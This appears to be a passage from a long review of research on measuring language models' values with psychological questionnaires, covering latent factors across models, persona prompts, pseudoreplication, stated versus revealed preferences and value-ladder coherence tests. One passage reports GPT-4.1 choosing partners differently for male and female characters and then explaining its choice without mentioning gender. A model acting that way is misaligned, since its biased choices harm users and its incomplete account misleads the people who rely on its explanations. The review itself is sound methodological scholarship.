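Comparing different models avoids treating repeated runs as different respondents. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model, in its default state, counted as one respondent. The questionnaires cover personality, emotion, thinking styles, mental health and well-being. Several concern values and attitudes, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a Schwartz values survey and the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory.

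The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to a single score, weighting each item by how strongly it was related to the questionnaire's main factor or component across the models. They then applied principal component analysis to the 45 scores, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. With 50 models and 45 unrelated scores, the first component would explain about 8% by chance. Although the questionnaires were meant to measure very different things, 32 of the 45 scores correlated with the first component, positively or negatively, at more than 0.50.

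Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims human experiences. The first hint came from an analysis of word meanings, in which items that mentioned bodily symptoms, bodily reactions and distress tended to correlate positively with the component. But wording explained only about 7% of the variation between items.

They also asked the models to answer as a typical human. If models differ in their willingness to say they have feelings, this instruction should reduce their disagreement, because describing a typical person's feelings doesn't require that claim. For each item, the researchers divided the variance between models under the neutral prompt by the variance under the human prompt. They then averaged each model's neutral answers to the items on which disagreement had fallen, giving more weight to larger falls.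 This average correlated at 0.864 with the component. Some of that correlation is expected because both scores use the same neutral answers. Disagreement also fell on items that were not about experience, and some of the largest falls were on items about persistence and appearance.

The most direct evidence comes from ratings by three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis. They scored 300 items on six properties, including how much inner experience each item attributes to the respondent and how socially desirable it would be to agree. The researchers used these ratings to predict how strongly each of the 289 items with enough data correlated with the component. Inner experience had a standardised coefficient of 0.23 and social desirability −0.41, while the other four properties had no clear effect. A model high on the component thus tends to accept statements about an inner life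 and reject flattering ones.

All six properties together explained 22.1% of the variation in the items' correlations with the component. The analysis did not estimate how much of the difference between models they explain. A general tendency to choose high numbers could explain part of the rest of the variation between items, since none of the six properties is the direction of an item's keying. It can't explain all of it, because such a tendency would raise all the answers, and some items correlate negatively with the component. A high score shows only that a model agrees with statements about having experiences, not that it has any.

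The 47.1% figure applies only to the 45 summary scores, and reducing a questionnaire to one score discards its other dimensions. In the Schwartz survey, for example, the first factor accounted for only about 20% of the variance in the items. Models could therefore differ in whether they favour security or self-direction without that difference appearing in the final analysis.

Plisiecki and colleagues report how many dimensions they found within each questionnaire before they reduced it. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory had one, so hostile and benevolent sexism did not separate as they do in people. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire had two dimensions, compared with five in the theory, and the Schwartz survey had three for its ten values. These counts are uncertain because only 34 to 40 models answered every item, and each questionnaire has 22 to 32 items. With so few respondents, parallel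 analysis detects only the largest factors. On longer questionnaires the counts are meaningless. For HEXACO, the procedure kept 30 dimensions from 31 models, the maximum for that number of respondents.

### When Schwartz's circle appears

With some prompts, models can reproduce the human arrangement of values. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to six models, all now superseded, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times for each of five prompts, with all the items in one conversation each time, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as a person with a certain name, as a person of a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as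 someone who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

For each prompt, the researchers calculated the correlations between the 19 values across the 300 conversations. They turned these correlations into a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They then rotated the map to match one based on 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between corresponding points, so a sum of 0 would be a perfect match.

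| Prompt | Misfit with the human map, across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Invented character | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value | 0.10–0.23 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first among the 19 values, while people rank it 16th. It ranked care for close others 18th, while people rank it first. Naming one value in the prompt produced a close match to the human results in all six models, even without instructions about the other 18.

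Rozen and colleagues explain how this happens. A model told to hold one value gives that value the highest score, gives its neighbours on Schwartz's circle slightly lower scores, and gives the values on the far side the lowest. In five of the six models, the scores followed a wave around the circle. A little trigonometry shows that this is enough to produce the human correlations. Let $\theta_k$ be the position of value $k$ on the circle, as an angle, and suppose that a model told to hold value $a$ gives value $k$ a score of $\cos(\theta_k - \theta_a)$. If the researchers assign $A$ values spaced evenly around the circle, the correlation between the scores for values $k$ and $l$ across conversations is

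$$r_{kl} = \frac{2}{A}\sum_a \cos(\theta_k - \theta_a)\cos(\theta_l - \theta_a) = \cos(\theta_k - \theta_l)$$

Neighbouring values then correlate at nearly 1 and opposite values at −1, which matches Schwartz's circle. The researchers create the differences between respondents by choosing which values to assign, so the correlations reflect the models' knowledge of which values go together. This is good evidence that the models learned the structure of human values from text, but not that their own default answers have that structure.

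Serapio-García and colleagues also used personas, in a widely cited study of personality in Google's PaLM models. Sühr and colleagues borrowed those personas but found considerably lower reliability. They suggest that the earlier study's 300-item inventory may be more reliable, or that PaLM may have been better at simulating a varied human population. Peereboom and colleagues object that Serapio-García and colleagues assessed validity from correlations between total scores, which can look right even when the items do not form the expected factors. In their own data, GPT-4's scores for honesty and malicious traits correlated negatively, as they do in people, although the items had no coherent structure.

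If personas only reveal a structure that the model already has, the structure should also appear without them, but so far it has not. When Sühr and colleagues removed the personas, the answers varied too little to analyse. When they created variation by fixing the first answer instead, the five traits did not appear. In Rozen and colleagues' study, the basic prompt gave the worst match to the human structure in most of the models. The human structure was clearest when the prompt specified a position on the same dimensions that the questionnaire measures, as one would expect from imitation.

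Personas can arguably still be counted as respondents, because a model may have no single set of values. Rozen and colleagues cite work by Kovač and colleagues in which context substantially changed the values that ChatGPT expressed. But the results then depend on which contexts researchers choose, and three hundred personas spread evenly over 19 values do not represent the prompts that users write. To describe a model's range of values in use, researchers would need a sample of real prompts. A human-like structure is still an advantage for social scientists who want simulated respondents.

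### Three models and fifteen runs

In *MOSAIC*, Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026) examined relations between questionnaires rather than between the items of one questionnaire. They combined nine questionnaires on morality, values, social attitudes and personality with four online games that pose moral dilemmas, for a total of 642 items. They gave all the items to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B five times each, at a temperature of 0.6, and compared the correlations between moral foundations and other traits with those from an earlier study of people.

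Some correlations found in people also appeared in the models. Models that scored high on care, for example, also scored high on empathy and low on psychopathy. Many other correlations were missing or reversed. In people, care correlates at −0.36 with support for some social groups dominating others, but in the models it correlated at 0.76. Models that scored higher for egalitarianism on one questionnaire scored lower for equality on another. Coppolillo and Ferrara conclude that the models may lack a coherent internal representation of these values. They rule out noise as an explanation because each model's answers barely changed between runs.

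That stability makes the evidence weaker, because five nearly identical runs of one model add almost no information about how models differ. The significance levels that Coppolillo and Ferrara report fit a sample of 15, which suggests that they counted each run as a separate respondent. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. If each of several models contributes $m$ runs, and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between models, then for estimating an average, $n$ runs are worth only

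$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With 15 runs, five per model, and a $\rho$ of 0.95, this is 3.1. If two normally distributed scores are completely unrelated, three randomly chosen models will still produce a correlation stronger than 0.76, in one direction or the other, about 45% of the time. The reversals could therefore easily be accidents of which three models the researchers picked. Coppolillo and Ferrara themselves say that they ran the models to validate the benchmark and not to draw general conclusions about them.

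The games allow comparisons within a single model, which do not depend on the number of models tested. Gemini preferred to save more lives in the Moral Machine, where the player decides whom a self-driving car should kill, but had no significant preference for doing so in My Goodness, where the player chooses who receives a $100 donation. Qwen favoured neither sex in the Moral Machine, women in My Goodness, and male embryos in Tinker Tots, a game about selecting embryos. The scenarios differ in many ways, so these changes may reflect something other than unstable values, but a single score for "preference for women" would not describe Qwen well.

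### What counts as a sample of models?

A sample of 50 models is much better than one of three, but it is still small compared with the 960 people Kahane and colleagues had for their 77 items. The models are also not independent. Plisiecki and colleagues' 50 came from 16 developers, with seven from OpenAI and six each from Google and Anthropic. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and different developers train on much of the same web text. A factor found in such a sample could reflect one company's training choices, repeated in several of its models. However, the main component does not simply sort models by developer. On a scale from about −10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5.

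It is also unclear what the sample should represent. A survey of British adults samples a known population and counts each adult once, but nobody has defined an equivalent population of models. Researchers could count every released version, count only those in wide use, or weight each model by its number of users, and these choices would give different averages and possibly different factors. Researchers also disagree about what an individual is. Peereboom and colleagues treat each completed questionnaire as a respondent, Rozen and colleagues treat a persona in one conversation as a respondent, and Plisiecki and colleagues count each model once.

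The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. A company choosing between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 needs dimensions on which models differ, so the respondents must be models. Factors from personas would not help, because two models could have the same knowledge of how human values fit together and still give opposite default answers. Even with models as respondents, a value they all share would not appear as a factor. If all 50 models firmly rejected torture, that attitude would not vary between them, but it would still matter to users.

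### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) proposes combining two kinds of validity that psychologists usually treat separately. The first is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure, and the second is whether a change in the score was caused by what the experimenter meant to change. Studies of models need both because a model's answer often serves as both a measurement and the outcome of an experiment. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences of GPT models. An experimenter who changed the labels along with the moral content of a dilemma could easily mistake one effect for the other.

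The evidence required depends on what researchers claim. If they use a model only as a tool, for instance to sort survey comments by topic, they need to show that it sorts accurately and consistently. If they claim that the model itself favours benevolence, they also need evidence that the questionnaire items group as expected and that the scores relate to other measures as they should. If they use a model to simulate people, its responses need to match data from a specific human population. The strongest claim, that a model works like a human mind, requires evidence about the processes inside the model.

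Lin's second proposal, the 2026 workflow, turns these principles into six stages: define the claim, validate the instrument, design the experiment, record exactly how it was run, analyse the data and limit the conclusions to what was tested. At the analysis stage, Lin requires researchers to account for answers that are not independent, either by averaging each model's runs or by using statistical methods for grouped data. Averaging would have reduced MOSAIC's 15 observations to three.

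The requirement for evidence of internal structure is harder to meet. One model in its default state cannot provide it, so researchers would have to validate the questionnaire across many models before using it to describe one. Testing threshold invariance between people and models would normally take hundreds of respondents in each group, and there are not hundreds of independent models. For now, a claim that a model is more benevolent than the average person rests on an assumption that nobody can properly test. Researchers can still report how models and people answered the same item under stated conditions, without claiming that the answers measure the same quality.

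Lin also recommends adapting psychological concepts to models instead of assuming that human ones apply. Researchers have started to do this. They have derived five factors from items written for models and recovered Schwartz's circle by scoring text that models write.

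## How can a value a model states be separated from one it endorses?

A model may rate honesty as very important and then recommend a white lie. Researchers cannot tell from these two answers whether the model has contradicted itself, because someone who values honesty can still care more about kindness in a particular case. To find out, they have to test the same value in several ways and compare the results.

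### From describing honesty to keeping it

Suppose a user asks a model for advice about a friend who has written a weak novel and plans to quit her job to promote it. The table shows five ways honesty could appear in the model's answers.

| What the model does | Example | What the answer is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the value | Explains why people care about honesty | Knowledge of the concept |
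| Claims the value | Answers "yes" when asked whether honesty matters to it | A self-report |
| Supports it in isolation | Rates "Tell her the novel isn't ready" as very close to its own view | Approval when nothing competes with honesty |
| Chooses it over another value | Prefers that response to "Encourage her to follow her dream" | Priority over kindness in this case |
| Keeps it | Makes the same choice after the options change places, after the text is reworded, or after considering the opposite case | A stable preference in this case |

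A model can pass any of these tests and still fail the next. For example, it can explain the code of medieval knights without claiming to follow it, and it can rate candour and encouragement equally highly when rating them separately.

Studies do not always distinguish a model's description of what people value from its own stated preferences. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) ask models whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. They treat the answer as the model's stated preference and compare it with the partner the model picks when playing a character called Peter or Kate. But the question is about how people behave, so a model could answer "yes" and pick the richer partner without contradicting itself.

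"Endorse" has no settled definition in this literature. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) uses it for a high rating of a single response, while *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) uses it for choices between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Under the stricter definition used here, a model endorses a value only if it reports the value when asked directly and still supports it when wording, format and competing values change. Researchers have rarely tested whether a model keeps a value after reflecting on it. Some compare a model's choices with and without reasoning beforehand, which is different from asking it to reconsider a choice it has already made.

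### The same situations in four formats

Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether different formats give the same results about a model's values. They used 5,144 situations from four existing collections covering social problems, everyday dilemmas, conflicts over the use of AI, and short moral choices. Each situation comes with two or five ready-made responses. The researchers ran the situations and responses on 35 configurations of open-weight models, 20 chat and 15 base, at a temperature of 0.

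In the rating format, the model gets one response at a time and picks one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the choice format, it gets two responses and picks the one closer to what it would do or endorse, and every pair appears in both orders. In the free format, it gets no responses and writes its own advice. Finally, the model chooses between its own earlier advice and each ready-made response, again in both orders.

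To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers scored each choice 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were equal. They averaged the scores within each collection, then across the four collections, and subtracted 0.5, the average expected by chance. They reported an effect as supported only if at least 80% of the answers in every collection were usable, the effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and no single collection was responsible for it.

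Ten configurations, all chat models, met these conditions. Seven more had a positive effect but failed at least one condition, and the other 18, mostly base models, gave too few usable answers. Among the ten, the median effect was 0.228, which corresponds to a score of 0.728. This score is hard to interpret because it depends on how many pairs had equal ratings. With no ties, the model would have picked the higher-rated response 73% of the time. If 40% of the pairs had been tied, it would have done so in 88% of the remaining pairs.

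The order of the options mattered in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. Because every pair appeared in both orders, a perfectly consistent model would choose the first option exactly half the time. Ministral 8B chose it 65.7% of the time. If $f_1$ is the share of pairs in which a model takes the first option both times, and $f_2$ the share in which it takes the second both times, then

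$$P(\text{first}) = 0.5 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}$$

For Ministral, $f_1 - f_2$ is 0.314, so at least 31% of its choices depended on the order. A figure near 50% would not prove consistency, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ could both be large and equal.

The strongest result was that models preferred their own advice. The researchers scored a comparison +1 if the model picked its own text in both orders, −1 if it picked the ready-made response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The average was positive in all 17 configurations with enough data, and the median was 0.790. If order never mattered, a score of 0.790 would mean the model's own text won about 90% of the time. Models may stand by what they write, or they may have preferred the better-argued text. For free advice, the researchers prompted the model to say what should be done and why, while many of the ready-made responses are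 brief actions without reasons. Advice written by a different model would have been a useful control.

Chetvergov and colleagues also computed a profile on Schwartz's ten values for each format. Across the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between the rating and choice profiles, 0.50 between choices and free advice, and 0.43 between ratings and free advice. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in ratings, self-direction and conformity in choices, and benevolence and security in free advice. Some of the agreement between ratings and choices may arise because both use the same ready-made responses, whereas the model writes new text each time it gives free advice.

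Profiles of free advice also depend on the program that scores the text. One scorer found no value in 47% of the answers, while another found several values in 96% of them. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on 200 of the same answers. The researchers make no claim either way about whether any model expresses the same values in free advice as in ratings, because no configuration had enough scorable text in all four collections.

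One situation, about a divorce, shows what averaging the formats would conceal. GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. In the choice format, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own advice was to consult a divorce lawyer, make a plan and gather resources. Chetvergov and colleagues keep the three results separate and set limits on what each can support:

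| Result | Justified conclusion | Unjustified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A high rating for one response | The model supported this response in isolation | It will choose the response over another |
| Ratings predict choices in both orders | Responses with higher ratings tended to win the choices tested | Ratings and choices express the same value |
| A scorer finds security in free advice | This scorer found security in this text | Security is a trait of the model, whichever scorer is used |

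### Ranking values from choices

A list of choices between pairs does not immediately give a ranking, because values meet different opponents and may win against one but lose to another. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value $a$ a strength $\theta_a$. The probability that $a$ wins against $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a} + e^{\theta_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \theta_b)}}$$

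A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula on a different scale.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Tim applied this method to a public dataset of 43,960 user questions, each written to bring two values into conflict. An automated grader had scored how strongly each model's response expressed the two values. For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" −0.02, a difference of 1.73. This implies that the model's responses express drama more strongly than restraint 85% of the time. Grok-4 had strengths of 3.69 and −3.41 for the same values, a difference of 7.10, which implies a rate of 99.9%. These percentages leave out a separate term that Tim added to account for questions whose phrasing favours one value.

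Tim tested the rankings by fitting the model to 90% of the questions and predicting which value would win in the rest. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. The dataset has 3,302 values, so each appears in only about 27 questions on average, which limits how accurate any ranking can be. In a small follow-up, an automated auditor held longer conversations with four models about 20 pairs of values. The rankings usually predicted which value would prevail, and were more reliable when the two values' estimated strengths were far apart.

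Low accuracy can have several causes. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose a language model chooses honesty over loyalty, loyalty over kindness, and kindness over honesty, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting strengths are then equal, so Bradley-Terry predicts 50% for every pair, as if the language model had no preferences. Bradley-Terry also assumes that each value has the same strength in every situation. A language model that puts honesty first in medicine and kindness first among friends would violate this assumption, even if its choices were perfectly predictable.

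Adding 5 to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the strengths rank values within one model but do not show how strongly the model holds them overall. Ipsative scores have the same limit.

### How the answer options change the gap

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from their choices. Mahajan and colleagues measured how closely the two agree in 24 models. The models' stated preferences come from abstract comparisons among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Their revealed preferences come from 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions that serve different values, though these are still answers to hypothetical questions. The researchers rank the values both ways and compute the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they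 are unrelated.

They varied whether the models had to choose a side or could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

| Abstract comparisons | Concrete dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher in general, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

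The researchers leave neutral answers out of the rankings because counting them would create too many ties. This explains the improvement in the second row. If a model has no preference between privacy and respect, a forced choice still records a win for one of them, and the order of the options may decide which. Allowing a neutral answer removes that arbitrary win and leaves only the comparisons where the model has a clear preference.

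The same exclusion explains the third row. Many models answered most dilemmas with "depends" or "equal preference", which left few decisions for the second ranking. A model that is neutral in 95% of the dilemmas leaves only 150 decisions for ranking 16 values. Those 150 may also be unusual cases in which one action is clearly better, whatever the model's general priorities.

Missing answers also affect the abstract ranking, since neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the models' abstract comparisons. Linking all 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15 comparisons that show a preference. The values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 remain, which is too few. A correlation of 0.7 therefore describes only the preferences that a model expresses.

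The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences thus depends partly on the protocol, and none of the three correlations for a model is its true consistency. Forced choices show which option a model favors when it cannot decline, while allowing neutral answers shows which preferences it still expresses. A reported difference in consistency between two models means little unless both had the same options and gave neutral answers at similar rates.

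Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet general questions in ten paraphrases each, then presented concrete cases. Claude took sides in the concrete cases but stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts demanded a choice, so the researchers excluded it. For the other two models, they measured how much the probability of following a principle changed between the general questions and the concrete cases. The average change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. A model that supported a principle in 90% of its general answers but followed it in 53% of its concrete choices would show a change of 0.37.

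Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by placing each model's own stated ranking in its instructions before it answered the dilemmas. If the models endorsed these rankings, the reminder should have raised the correlation or left it unchanged. Instead, it often lowered the correlation, and did so consistently in Claude models. The experiment is not decisive, because an ordered list of 16 values may be hard to apply to a dilemma that involves only a few of them.

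### Separating values from methods

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), used moral foundations theory to compare abstract and concrete judgements by GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long superseded. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how relevant considerations such as unfair treatment are to right and wrong. They also judged 68 vignettes describing particular violations, such as a student copying answers in an exam or a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon. Someone who rates fairness as highly relevant should also judge the student and the runner harshly, and people's answers followed this pattern in previous studies.

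Both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument but contradicted themselves between the two. Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, though they acknowledge that deception is probably the wrong word for what a language model does. Alternatively, the consistency within each instrument could come from its format, since all its items share the same instructions and rating scale. In that case, it would disappear when the format changed.

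The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959, is a standard tool in psychology for separating these influences. Researchers measure at least two qualities with at least two methods and correlate all the scores across respondents. The following invented example uses ratings and free advice to measure honesty and loyalty in a large sample of models.

| | Honesty, rated | Loyalty, rated | Honesty, advice | Loyalty, advice |
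|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, rated | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Loyalty, rated | 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Honesty, advice | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Loyalty, advice | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1 |

The scores depend more on the method of measurement than on the value being measured. A model's rating of honesty correlates at only 0.25 with the honesty of its advice, whereas honesty and loyalty correlate at 0.60 when both are measured by the same method.

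A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose each score is the sum of a value, an effect of the method and noise, and that the two methods' effects are unrelated. Let $\tau$ be the share of the variance that comes from the value, $\mu$ the share from the method and $\phi$ the correlation between the two values themselves. The three kinds of correlation in the table are then

$$\begin{aligned} r_{\text{same value, different methods}} &= \tau = 0.25 \\ r_{\text{different values, same method}} &= \phi\tau + \mu = 0.60 \\ r_{\text{different values, different methods}} &= \phi\tau = 0.10 \end{aligned}$$

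Subtracting the last line from the second gives $\mu = 0.50$. Half of the variance comes from the method, a quarter from the value and a quarter from noise.

Chetvergov and colleagues advise against averaging scores from different formats, but the matrix suggests that averaging makes sense if the formats share even a weak common value, because it reduces the variance specific to each format. In the example, the value accounts for 25% of the variance in one honesty score, 40% in the average of two formats, and 62.5% in the average of five formats with the same properties. If the formats have no value in common, their average doesn't measure one, however many are included. Researchers therefore need the correlations between formats before they combine the scores.

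*Virtue Semantics* measures the relative importance that Llama 3, Gemini and GPT-4 models give to different virtues, using several methods that ought to agree. All the models were inconsistent to some degree. Even the most consistent model's combined ranking did not neatly match its choices in simple moral dilemmas.

The length of an answer can also affect which values appear in it. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave ten small models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In the short format, the models only chose an action, and the researchers inferred the importance of 301 values from these choices. In the long format, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more important.

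The short and long formats agreed weakly, though somewhat better in models with alignment training. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of length, because one format uses choices between actions and the other uses the order of arguments. Comparisons among long answers are less affected by this problem. Answers with 10 arguments agreed more closely with those containing 20 than with those containing 5, particularly on everyday dilemmas. A user who asks for a brief reply may therefore see different priorities from one who asks for a thorough reply.

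Random variation also limits how well the formats can agree. If repeated long answers correlated at 0.5 with each other and repeated short answers at 0.8, the expected correlation between the formats would be at most $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.63$, even if both measured the same values. Nair and Wang found that OLMo 7B's repeated long answers were not very consistent, which probably explains part of its weak agreement between formats. All their models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models now in common use.

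### Making one option steadily better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests coherence without comparing formats. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier concluded that large models have coherent preferences between possible states of the world. Ajayi and colleagues took statements from that study and turned each into a "value ladder" of seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. If the original describes a recession, for example, each lower version describes a deeper recession and each higher version a milder one.

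A model that prefers a moderate recession to some other outcome should also prefer a mild recession to that outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human reviewers identified 35 that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. The researchers kept 100 ladders. They compared each step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven steps win against one statement. A curve passes if the winning rate never falls from one step to the next:

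$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7$$

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. But on average only 59.5% of the curves passed, from 10.1% for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could tell which version was better, but in many cases they chose it less often than the worse version when each was compared with the same third statement.

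The pass rate makes the problem look larger than it is, because one small dip is enough to fail. If dips occurred independently at each of the six steps, a chance of about 8% per step would be enough to lower the pass rate to 59.5%. Ajayi and colleagues recognise this and report that a curve that never falls fits the data closely in most cases. They still argue that a coherent model should pass nearly every time.

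The test can also err in the other direction, because it passes curves that never change. A model that always picks the third statement has a winning rate of 0 at all seven steps. One that always picks the first option has a constant rate of 0.5, because half of the trials use each order. A model can therefore get a high pass rate by ignoring how good the outcome is. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58% of its curves had a statistically detectable trend, the lowest share of any model.

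This weakness complicates the main positive finding, that reasoning improves coherence. For all three sizes of GPT-5.4, letting the model reason before answering raised the pass rate and reduced the share of curves with a detectable trend.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning | Detectable trend without reasoning | Detectable trend with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
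| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Some of the improvement may come from curves that became flat, not from curves that began to rise in the right order, so the pass rate among curves with a detectable trend would be a better measure. Reasoning did not help every model, and it lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models were not always more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

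Ajayi and colleagues found low pass rates for personal freedom (three ladders) and religion (one ladder), and high pass rates for life and species (four ladders). They suggest that models reproduce the moral disagreements in their training text. That explanation is plausible, but so few ladders provide little evidence for it.

### Unstable values or sensitivity to context?

A model that supports honesty in one test and not in another may have no stable attitude to honesty, in which case its answers would depend on the particular wording and options in the prompt. Or it may have a stable attitude that takes circumstances into account. Most people think honesty matters more when a doctor discusses a diagnosis than when a guest comments on dinner, and acting on that view isn't inconsistent. Gu and colleagues likewise do not regard sensitivity to context as a fault in itself, but they warn that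 it could make a model unreliable in legal or other high-stakes decisions.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by rewording each situation many times without changing its facts. Let $p_c$ be the share of wordings of situation $c$ in which the model chooses the honest response, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these shares across situations. The total variance of the choices then splits into two parts:

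$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \operatorname{Var}(p_c) + \overline{p_c(1 - p_c)}$$

The variance in a model's choices comes partly from differences between situations and partly from changes of wording within a situation. Suppose one model chooses honesty in 95% of the wordings of a situation about a diagnosis and 15% of the wordings of one about dinner, while another chooses it in 60% and 50%. Both choose honesty 55% of the time overall, but differences between the situations account for 65% of the variance in the first model's choices and only 1% in the second's. The first model has a predictable attitude to honesty that depends on context, while the second has hardly any predictable attitude to it.

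The order effects that Chetvergov and colleagues found support the view that some preferences are unstable, because the order in which options are listed is morally irrelevant. Failures on value ladders are also hard to attribute to context, since the competing statement stays the same while the outcome improves. However, ratings predicted choices better than chance in all 17 configurations with enough data, and in all four collections. This pattern would be unlikely if the models' answers depended only on superficial features of the prompt, but it may reflect a general preference for sensible responses rather than any particular value.

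Low agreement between abstract and concrete answers is the most ambiguous evidence. When Gu and colleagues questioned GPT-4.1, it answered that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then chose to swerve an autonomous car into one person to save five, but not into two people to save five. The researchers count the refusal to hit two people as a departure from utilitarianism, which would favour killing two to save five. But the general question mentioned only one death, so a model that accepts sacrifices up to some limit could give all three answers consistently.

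A model's choices can vary predictably with context and still be unacceptable. When GPT-4.1 played Peter, it chose a more attractive partner over a richer one, but when it played Kate, with the same looks and income, it chose the richer one. Asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and financial stability but not gender. A model that did this every time would have a high share of variance between situations, like the first model in the honesty example. Statistics can identify which features of a situation change a model's choices, but deciding whether they should requires a moral judgement.

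## Do value scores predict what models do?

A company that wants a model to write fair reference letters could give it a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether women are too easily offended. It could also have the model write letters for men and women and compare them. The questionnaire takes far less work, but it is useful only if the answers predict whether the letters are fair. Psychologists call a test's relation to behaviour in realistic settings its ecological validity.

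Researchers have examined this in two ways. Some compare models to see whether those with higher scores for a value also show more of it in their writing and advice. Others check whether each model's behavior matches its own stated values. If every model rated benevolence highly and gave benevolent advice, each model's behavior would match its stated values, but a buyer could not use the scores to pick the most benevolent model.

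### Letters, housing and moral advice

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung and colleagues gave three questionnaires to 17 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and paired each questionnaire with a task. One questionnaire, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, has eight items about whether black Americans' disadvantages are due to a lack of effort or to discrimination.

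| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph | How far letters for men favour words such as "ambitious", and letters for women words such as "warm" |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | 200 requests for neighbourhoods in ten US cities, from users who say they are black or white | How much better off the neighbourhoods suggested to white users are, on an index of income, rent, unemployment and four other indicators |
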